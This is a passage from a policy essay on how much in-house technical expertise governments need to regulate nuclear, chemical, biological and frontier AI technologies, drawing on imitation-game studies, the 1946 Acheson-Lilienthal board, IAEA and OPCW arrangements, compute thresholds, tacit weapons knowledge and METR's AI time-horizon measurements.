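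Their test is a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, with a human pretender in place of a computer. According to UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), an expert on gravitational waves set seven questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

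The test was small, and its rules helped Collins. Collins and Evans say that the organisers banned mathematical and personal questions, edited the answers to remove stylistic clues, and had the judges focus on substance. The ban on mathematics matters for governing because an official who can discuss an enrichment plant but can't check a calculation about its output will need a colleague who can.

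*An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more elaborate test, which compared Collins's answers to eight technical questions with those of gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. His marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than those of the other groups. This suggests that long contact with a field can be worth more than general scientific training, so a government can't assume that any physicist will do. Collins also marked the answers himself, and his marking was much closer to the gravitational-wave physicists' than the other groups' was. This is stronger evidence for the understanding view than his own answers are, because officials spend more time judging other people's technical claims than making their own. His expertise had declined a little in the ten years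 between the tests. Still, these results come from one unusually dedicated person, who also wrote the study.

Imitation games give this view some support. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that people well immersed in a group's language, such as colour-blind people who have spent their lives listening to people who see colours, can be indistinguishable in conversation from those who share the group's practices.

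Two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, argue that deep understanding must be based on practice, and that what people understand depends on whether they have heard about an activity, watched it or done it. Trainees in their research found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, agree that seeing a practice makes learning more efficient, but reply that the trainees' experience does not show what longer and more intensive conversation could have achieved.

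A government does not have to settle this dispute, because its experts can tour a plant, watch an experiment or test a model themselves. The view that understanding is enough requires only that people can learn to judge frontier work through some mixture of talking, watching and testing.

Secrecy around dangerous work is a bigger problem. Collins learned from scientists willing to argue with him, but a weapons designer may be forbidden to talk, and a company's engineers may have reasons not to. Some of what practitioners know also can't be put into words, as weapons designers have found. Collins and Evans accept that nobody learns to do something from conversation alone, but they think conversation can teach enough to judge it.

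The imitation game can't show whether someone like Collins would notice a danger that the physicists had missed. Judges compare the answers with what people in the field already think, so a player can do well by knowing the field's current opinions, including its mistakes. This limitation matters more for judging threats from new technology, where experts may not yet have an opinion, than for checking whether a company has followed an established method.

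Collins and Evans also suspect that this kind of expertise fades or becomes distorted without continued contact with practitioners. If so, a state can do without builders of its own only if builders somewhere will talk to its experts. The standard is also demanding. Collins passed the first test after nearly a decade of deep immersion, which he and Evans admit is impossible for most people. They suggest that others ask themselves which questions they could not answer, and whether those gaps undermine the claims they want to make. Officials could do the same before advising a minister.

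### What the 1946 board learned in seven weeks

The board that wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report had much less time. Oppenheimer was its only physicist, although two of the company executives, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, had senior technical jobs. The members toured the bomb project's sites and spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists. They met nearly continuously for almost three weeks at the end. The officers of the wartime bomb project gave them what the members called "unlimited access" to the facts they needed.

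Barnard and colleagues say that the problem at first seemed so difficult that they expected only to list possible plans, with their strengths and weaknesses, and to recommend none. The five men began with very different views, but after a month they agreed that a workable plan was possible and agreed on its essentials. They described this process because they thought others would have a similar experience if they could study the alternatives closely and absorb the most important facts. For security reasons they could not publish everything they had learned, but they thought the published facts were enough for a useful appraisal of their conclusions.

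This is good evidence that people who have never built a bomb can learn enough to design rules for controlling bombs. The board had to understand which activities were dangerous, how conspicuous they were and what a country would need to get from a mine to a weapon, but not how to make the weapon work. It helped that a few facts, such as the need for uranium, settled a great deal. People studying a field with fewer settled facts would probably learn less in seven weeks. The board also had to make only one recommendation. An intensive course may be enough for a legislator voting on a treaty, but an analyst who follows a foreign programme for years has to keep learning.

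The board's report was unanimous, but the other members may have agreed because they trusted Oppenheimer, who knew far more than they did and was its main author, rather than because they understood the subject. They did have ways of checking what he told them, since they could question scientists at the sites and two of them had technical careers. Acheson's committee also discussed a draft with the board at length, which led to changes. Oppenheimer was not the only person in the process who knew the subject well, because the committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

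Supporters of the view that understanding is enough can fairly reply that they never expected officials to learn without teachers, but a state still has to find those teachers. The United States had Oppenheimer and the scientists at Los Alamos because it had just built an atomic bomb. A country without such a programme would have had to find teachers elsewhere, with fewer people of its own who could tell when a teacher was wrong.

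In AI, most of the people who could teach regulators work for the companies that governments want to regulate. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that regulators may need to be close to frontier development to anticipate new risks. The brief considers several ways of getting closer, including temporary staff exchanges with companies, advisory panels and joint research. All of them can help, but von Knebel warns that an agency that gains access to experts without building up its own knowledge may become more dependent on them over time. Cohen and Levinthal's formula supports this warning, since an agency with no absorptive capacity gains little from even the best advice. An agency can reduce the risk of dependence by learning from several people who work for different employers, and by having its own staff do enough research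 to tell when those people disagree for good reasons.

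## The view that a state can rely on others or on simple rules

Many governments cannot afford even a small research team for every dangerous technology. A country of five million people may have some good nuclear engineers, but it probably does not also have current specialists in nerve agents, engineered viruses and frontier AI. It still joins treaties and passes laws on several of these subjects. Supporters of the reliance view think borrowed experts and simple rules are enough for that work.

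### Sharing experts between countries

Governments have shared nuclear inspectors for decades. By June 2025, 191 states had agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. Togo's government, for example, benefits from an inspection in Japan without employing anyone who could carry it out.

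The agency borrows much of its expertise. It has laboratories near Vienna, but it also sends samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. New inspectors take a six-month course, and member states lend nuclear sites and some of their staff for much of the agency's training.

The IAEA also relies on the judgement of outside experts. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it produce a standard estimate of how long a country would need to process a bomb's worth of material in a hidden plant. The agency now sorts a country's possible routes to a bomb by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and checks the short routes most often.

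The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, can ask approved laboratories to analyse samples from a factory or the scene of a suspected attack. By March 2026 it had designated 29 laboratories in 24 countries and had temporarily suspended four of the laboratories, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). China, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and the United States each have at least one, so the laboratories are not all in one bloc. However, outsiders have to take some of the process on trust, because the OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

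To keep its place, a laboratory must take regular tests and earn at least two As and a B in its last three. In the test that finished in early 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the results (OPCW, 2026). Japan's laboratory and one of India's two had recently received Cs in two consecutive tests. A government on its own might not notice that its experts' work had got worse, so a shared system can help even a country with many experts.

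The reliance view can be right about most states but not all, because some must maintain the expertise that the others rely on. The convention has more than 190 members, and nearly nine in ten of them rely on laboratories in other countries. They can do so only because 24 governments maintain their own laboratories, which takes long-term investment.

Chemical analysis is also unusually easy to share because organisers can test laboratories on samples of known composition. Judgements about the dangers of a new AI model cannot be checked in the same way, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

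Shared inspection also works only where inspectors have access. The IAEA can no longer draw conclusions about 13 states whose old form of agreement suspends its right to check them, and it ended all field checks in Iran in February (IAEA 2026).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency of this kind for AI. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up, begin by testing new models, and might eventually inspect data centres. Only countries whose domestic rules it had certified could import the most advanced chips. Such an agency could do for a country with no AI companies much of what the IAEA does for Togo, but its first staff would have to come from the few governments that had already hired experts.

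### Uranium as an anchor

A government can also reduce the expertise it needs by choosing rules that are easy to apply. The 1946 board thought it had found such a rule. It rejected inspection as the main safeguard but wanted to make the remaining inspection as simple as possible, and it started from nuclear physics.

Barnard and colleagues explained that rearranging atomic nuclei releases energy on a large scale only when very light nuclei join, as in the sun, or very heavy ones split. A bomb or a power station needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each split nucleus split others, and uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain one. A reactor can turn thorium, another heavy metal, into bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The board also wanted to control thorium, in case some uranium escaped the system.

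Geology also helped, because rich deposits of both metals occur only in special conditions, which limits the area anyone has to watch. The board called such settled facts "firm anchor points" for a system of control.

The physics alone does not produce a bright-line rule, since people also mine uranium for peaceful purposes. If a treaty allowed peaceful mining, an inspector at a mine would have to find out where the ore went and what the buyer meant to do with it. That is much harder than finding a mine that should not exist, so the board proposed letting only the Atomic Development Authority mine uranium. Anyone else's mine would then be a "red light", whatever its owner said, and nobody would have to wait for evidence of misuse. The same would apply to a reactor that made plutonium.

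An official could enforce this rule with little more than a radiation detector and a list of the Authority's mines, but writing it would take far more knowledge. The board wanted a system that would stay valid for "the next decade or two", with room to add other materials if physicists found that they would work, and it wanted the Authority to survey the world's deposits continually. Because the few people who write and revise the rule need this expertise and the many who enforce it do not, a small country would need fewer experts of its own.

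Governments never created the monopoly, so nobody has tested the rule. Under current treaties a country may mine and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so IAEA inspectors have to do the difficult job the board wanted to avoid. Some of the agency's 3,000 field checks a year are needed because there is no bright-line rule.

A bright-line rule fails if new technology makes it possible to get round it, and cheaper enrichment is the obvious candidate. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a tonne contains about 7 kilograms. A plant whose waste is still 0.3 per cent uranium-235 recovers about 4 of those kilograms, so it needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium for a bomb. A plant that recovered all of the uranium-235 would still need about 3.5 tonnes.

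Better enrichment technology can cut the uranium needed by less than half, but it can cut a plant's size and electricity use by far more, as centrifuges did. A rule that relied on spotting huge factories would therefore have failed, while one that relied on uranium would still have worked.

The rule is easiest to enforce at the mine. Six tonnes of uranium metal would fit under a kitchen table, but producing it from ore that is one part in a thousand uranium, a common grade, would require mining thousands of tonnes. An enforcer who missed the mine would find the uranium much harder to detect afterwards. The most likely way around the rule is a cheap method of extracting uranium from sources that nobody watches, and the board wanted the Authority to study how to recover the metal from material that contains very little of it.

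### Rules about chips and computation

Advocates of simple rules for AI would like the computing power used to train a model to serve the purpose that uranium served in 1946. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold above which governments gave a model extra scrutiny. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release.

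Chips are easier to watch than software. Belfield suggested that the largest AI training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how governments could halt dangerous training altogether by controlling advanced chips. A global registry would track the chips, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. The chips could also stop working without a renewed licence or refuse to join large clusters. The co-authors accept that some of the hardware is not ready. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced training.

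More efficient training is the equivalent of cheaper enrichment. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes $C_0$ operations to train today, and that better methods divide the computation needed by $k$ every year. After $t$ years it takes

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{k^t}$$

If $C_0$ is 10²⁶ operations and $k$ is 3, a figure chosen for illustration, training a model with the same ability takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. A threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would not cover that model. To cover it, regulators would have to lower the threshold 27-fold in three years, and by then many more organisations would be able to train above the new level.

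Producing a given amount of uranium-235 takes a minimum amount of ore, because no enrichment plant can extract more than the ore contains. There is no known minimum for the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Belfield concedes that the case for rules about computation would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

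The two proposals also move the threshold in opposite directions. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it always covers only the few largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than before. Both approaches make sense, but a single threshold can't both rise to keep regulators' attention on the newest models and fall to keep a known danger out of reach.

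Someone also has to choose the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do, but those tests require much of the expertise that the simple rule was supposed to replace. A small country could save a lot of work by copying a larger country's threshold, but it would also copy any mistakes. Belfield uses the threshold mainly to decide which models deserve a closer look. That seems the safer use, though the regulator still needs experts to examine those models.

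### Bans led by states without the technology

Some supporters of the reliance view think technical detail doesn't usually decide whether a ban happens. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines. Six organisations had begun the campaign for it in 1992, including the Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines, and Handicap International, which treats people injured by them. Earlier talks had worked by consensus, so a few military powers could block stronger rules. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately.

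Campaigners for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines knew what mines did to people and did not need to know how to design a better one. The rule was also easy to apply. The treaty covers any mine that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, and members may keep only a few for training.

The Mine Ban Treaty is good evidence that determined governments can get a ban without leading the field. It is much weaker evidence about frontier technologies, because a landmine is a simple and familiar device. More than 160 countries had joined by 2025, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never did. That year, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave because they feared Russia, not because they had learned anything new about mines.

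The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a UN conference adopted in 2017, goes further but has less support from military powers. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, it prohibits developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 members and that all nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

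South Africa, which presided over the conference, built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Most of the other members have never had a weapons programme, and they did not need one to decide never to build a bomb.

Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its law on compensation for test victims. As the campaign's leader, Parke has an interest in this claim. Even if the conference did prompt these steps, they help people harmed by past tests and do not reduce any country's arsenal.

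A ban that the owners of a weapon have not joined cannot do much to protect people from it. It can still stop members from acquiring the weapon, and it may gradually make possession less respectable, although that is hard to measure. It also postpones the questions that need the most expertise. VietnamPlus reports that members still want to develop a way to verify disarmament, which they will need only if a country with weapons joins.

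An AI treaty among countries with no frontier companies would have the same weakness, unless its members controlled something that the companies needed. A few countries do, including the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. A ban that included the Netherlands could therefore affect American and Chinese developers even if their governments stayed out. The Dutch government would need only to be willing to use that power and to have enough advice to know which machines mattered.

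### Who decides, and whether governments want to

Relying less on experts also has democratic appeal. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist, argued that American officials were handing AI policy to technologists, who have blind spots of their own. By Mittelsteadt's count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Congressman Ted Lieu wanted an expert agency because he thought legislators lacked the knowledge to write the rules themselves.

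The main example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide computing power for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described the proposed service in detail but gave only two paragraphs to whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI, the problem the service was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thought this was a question for economists, and cited market research suggesting that cost was not a barrier in most cases. That may not be true at the frontier, where Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars, but Mittelsteadt's objection that the wrong people studied the question would still apply.

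Engineering also cannot settle how much risk a country should accept or who should bear it. A government that treats these questions as technical can make a political choice without noticing.

The argument supports the reliance view less clearly than it might seem to. A ministry with no specialists has to get advice from outside, often from the companies it regulates, and may defer to that advice more than a ministry with its own specialists would. Mittelsteadt accepts that most government bodies have too little technical capacity, and wants them to have economists, lawyers and others as well as technical staff. Barnard and colleagues likewise wanted politicians to test the board's conclusions for themselves, with help from experts.

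Some people who want strict AI regulation argue that governments lack the will to regulate, and that hiring engineers will not produce a law legislators do not want. Hiring them could even make such a law less likely, they say, if engineers tend to be keener on AI than other people. The American block on two of Anthropic's models, which seems to have depended little on the government's own tests, is some evidence for the claim about will. So is the failure of the 1946 plan, since the United States had the best nuclear experts in the world.

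But a willing government can also fail for lack of knowledge. Mittelsteadt gives the example of Healthcare.gov, the website where Americans were supposed to buy health insurance from 2013. The administration badly wanted it to work, but the launch was a disaster because the government lacked the technical capacity to build it. Hiring takes time, so a government that waits to hire experts until it wants to act may be unable to act.

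Political will can also depend on knowledge. Pictures of people who had lost legs were enough to persuade many governments to ban landmines. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. A legislator who cannot tell which experts to believe can easily justify putting off a decision.

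## How fast expert knowledge goes out of date

A government that delays hiring experts, or trains its officials only once, is counting on expert knowledge to last. People lose skills they no longer practise, even if their field doesn't change. Even if they remember everything they learned, their knowledge can become outdated as others advance the field. A bomb designer who stops designing loses practical skill over many years, while an AI researcher who leaves a leading company may misjudge the newest models within months.

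### Skills that disappear when practice stops

Practitioners rely heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn through practice and contact with other practitioners rather than from documents. For example, hardly anyone could learn to ride a bicycle from a manual.

In 1995 two Edinburgh sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, challenged the belief that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. Their article is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They accepted that the physics is in too many books to disappear. But they argued that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for perhaps two generations, the people with the practical skills would die without passing them on, and a country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it.

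The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In 1942, Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems were in engineering, such as casting explosives without bubbles and making every detonator fire at the same instant.

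MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then, designers had programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but they said the programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the test came within 25 per cent of it. They used their own judgement to decide which results to trust, and one designer had tried and failed to set that judgement down in a secret textbook. A new designer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

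Many of the people who said that computers could not replace experience opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so the claim suited them. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew this, but pointed out that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

The rest of the evidence comes from the spread of the atomic bomb. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos and still took five years to make its own copy. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Even inside the United States, the new laboratory at Livermore had full access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first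 two bombs failed.

These histories are weaker evidence than they seem. Each foreign programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore had deliberately chosen unusual designs. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the idea that newcomers needed the Americans' personal skills.

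### Programmes that missing skills slowed but did not stop

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time for diplomacy or sanctions. North Korea fits this description. Its first test, in 2006, was widely judged a partial failure, but by 2017 it had exploded a far larger bomb.

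The delay can be short. Iran had all the materials it needed to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but many of the centrifuges broke apart and its engineers did not know why. They found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work before its technicians started wearing gloves.

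MacKenzie and Spinardi give several reasons why reinventing the bomb would be easier than inventing it. Everyone now knows it can work. Engineers can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or from work on conventional explosives. A country might also settle for a crude device. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

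Machines can also take over skills. In the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to use it. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to make up for missing skills by buying vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it was short of skilled staff and had no nuclear bomb by 1991. Lack of skill was not the only reason, because an Israeli air raid had wrecked its reactor in 1981.

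Designing a weapon on paper seems to need the least practice. According to the science magazine Nautilus, Livermore in the 1960s asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium.

Governments judging a foreign programme need to estimate how much a lack of skill will delay it, and they can get this wrong if they know only the latest methods. According to Dennis, intelligence agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off. Iraq instead used calutrons, the electromagnetic machines that had enriched uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. An engineer who remembered Oak Ridge might have been more useful than a specialist in modern centrifuges.

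### Keeping judgement alive without nuclear tests

The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992 but kept thousands of weapons. Its laboratories therefore had to vouch for ageing bombs without exploding them, and to train people who would never see a nuclear test. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, the government paid for every kind of evidence short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories received some of the world's most powerful supercomputers to simulate tests. They also continued underground experiments in Nevada that shocked plutonium without starting a full chain reaction, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

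Some nuclear weapons designers dreaded a halt to testing because they had seen one before. During the moratorium that began in 1958, several senior people left, and the rest came to trust their calculations more. One veteran told MacKenzie and Spinardi that young designers believed the calculations most of all once the older designers had gone. Without tests, designers may never see a good prediction fail, and so may not learn when to doubt the computer.

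Smaller changes worried the laboratories too. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied Livermore, describes design teams alarmed by a decision to use a new epoxy in an old weapon. The teams also had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades.

More than thirty years later, the programme has kept the laboratories working and brought in a new generation of scientists, who understand the basic physics better than their predecessors did. But senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos told the Institute for Advanced Study's writer that the weapons' reliability still ultimately depends on their experts' judgement. Few of those experts can have much experience of testing, since a designer who was 30 at the last test is now 64. *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101*, a primer for policy specialists, describes the people who built the arsenal as having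 "faded into history".

Without exploding a weapon, it is hard to tell whether the new generation's judgement is as good as the old one's. Laser experiments give a partial check. Simulations had led Livermore's scientists to expect that by 2012 their giant laser would make a fusion reaction release more energy than the laser delivered to it, but this did not happen until December 2022. The simulations were wrong about something important, and a generation without nuclear tests gained useful experience by finding out why.

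None of this tests the uninvention argument, because the work never stopped. South Africa, which dismantled its bombs more than thirty years ago, is a closer test, but it has not tried to rebuild them, so nobody knows how much of the expertise it has lost. A state can also give up expertise on purpose, as the United States began to do when it ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse.

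A government's weapons design skills fade over decades but take five or ten years to teach. It has plenty of time to notice its designers retiring, but it can't quickly replace them if it waits until the last one has left.

### Knowledge that goes stale while people still remember it

AI has the opposite problem, because the work is speeding up. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, explains its "time horizon" measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person two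 hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

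If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, a picture that is $L$ months old understates it by a factor of

$$F = 2^{L/D}$$

When $D$ is 3.6 and $L$ is 7, the exponent is 1.94 and $F$ is about 3.9. An official who learned in the spring that the best models could manage seven-hour tasks would now be dealing with models that can manage 27-hour tasks. The table compares the current rate with the older one.

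| Age of the picture | Understated by, if doubling takes 7 months | Understated by, if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

Information about a new AI model reaches officials after several delays. A company finishes training the model, tests it and perhaps uses it privately for months before releasing it. Outside evaluators then need time to test it and write a report. METR's investigation of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At the current rate, time horizons grow by about 60 per cent in 11 weeks. Anthropic had by then trained three unreleased models since the summer.

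Anthropic removed from the published report the majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An official who reads everything that is published can therefore still be out of date.

### What the time horizon does not measure

A model that handles tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous or useful. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, which is rarely true of office work. A time horizon measured at 50 per cent reliability is also a poor guide to jobs where failure has serious consequences. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than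 people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

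In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such curves badly overstate what AI can do in real work and how quickly it is improving. Figures from inside AI companies support the first claim. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's models finished unaided 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their horizon on this work at two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

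But the same data show that knowledge of how AI performs on real work also goes out of date quickly. In March the models' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 per cent. By October it was 35 per cent on tasks twice as long. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If that continues, a year-old estimate of the length of research task AI can manage will be too low by a factor of more than three, which is much less than ten but still enough to mislead a minister.

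Specialists misjudge the pace too. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Less than two months later a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests the January forecast was better than Cotra thought in March, though the comparison is loose because the figure comes from different tasks.

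An official who knows how fast models are improving can partly update an old estimate of their overall ability by extrapolating. This works as long as the trend holds, but the rate of improvement has roughly doubled. Extrapolation does not reveal surprises, such as a new kind of attack or a safeguard that has stopped working. Officials learn about those only from people who are testing the current models.

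### Which tasks can use old knowledge

Basic facts about uranium and plutonium have hardly changed in eighty years. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five introductory lectures at Los Alamos that already contained the essential idea of the bomb. A diplomat who learned from them why uranium-235 and plutonium matter would still be right today. Because these facts are so stable, the 1946 board could build its plan around uranium. Knowledge of how countries enrich uranium has gone out of date faster, but still over decades.

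Enforcing a rule about these metals therefore takes little new knowledge, and planning for a nuclear accident also relies on stable facts about radiation and the body. By contrast, people defending a hospital's computers against attackers who use AI need to know what this month's models can do.

Judging threats takes both knowledge that lasts and knowledge that soon goes out of date. An analyst of nuclear programmes has to remember old methods, as Iraq's calutrons showed, and rarely encounters a new one. An analyst of AI has to relearn every few months what models can do, but not the mathematics behind them.

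Officials can write rules that stay current in a fast-moving field. A law that lists dangerous abilities will soon be incomplete, but a law that requires companies to test their most capable models, released or not, and report the results can stay the same while the tests change. Treaties need the same care because they take so long to negotiate. The ban on nuclear tests took more than two years, from 1994 to 1996. At METR's current rate, time horizons would grow a hundredfold in two years, so a limit based on what models could do when talks began would be obsolete by the time governments signed it.

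At the same rate, evaluators who tested a company's best model a month after its training ended would understate the time horizon by about 20 per cent, while a national laboratory a year behind the leaders would give its government an estimate ten times too low. A government trying to keep up with AI learns more from early access to the leading models, for as long as it has that access, than from a trailing model of its own.

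## Whether experts at the frontier judge threats better

Experts with current knowledge ought to judge threats better than others, but this is hard to check because governments rarely learn whether an assessment was right. They did learn in three cases. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme, Israel hid a plutonium plant from visiting American scientists, and American intelligence agencies mistook Iraqi rocket parts for uranium centrifuge parts. A fourth case, the testing of AI models by the British and American governments in 2026, is still going on. In each case, experts may have known or seen too little, or leaders may not have listened to them.

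### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party had secretly approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, which grew to 40 or 50 facilities.

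The West did not grasp the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. The order of events fits the frontier view, since a country that had stopped developing the weapons failed for almost twenty years to see what its rival was doing. But the specialists who have studied the programme attribute the failure more to secrecy and disbelief than to lost expertise.

Christopher Davis, who worked for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, comes closest to blaming lost knowledge. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for American television, he says a new generation came to believe that the Americans had given up biological weapons because they did not work. In fact, the American programme was highly successful when Nixon closed it. The mistake made a Soviet programme seem pointless, but a retired weapons scientist could have quickly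 corrected it. Davis puts more blame on complacency, which he describes as "going to sleep" once a treaty seemed to have solved the problem.

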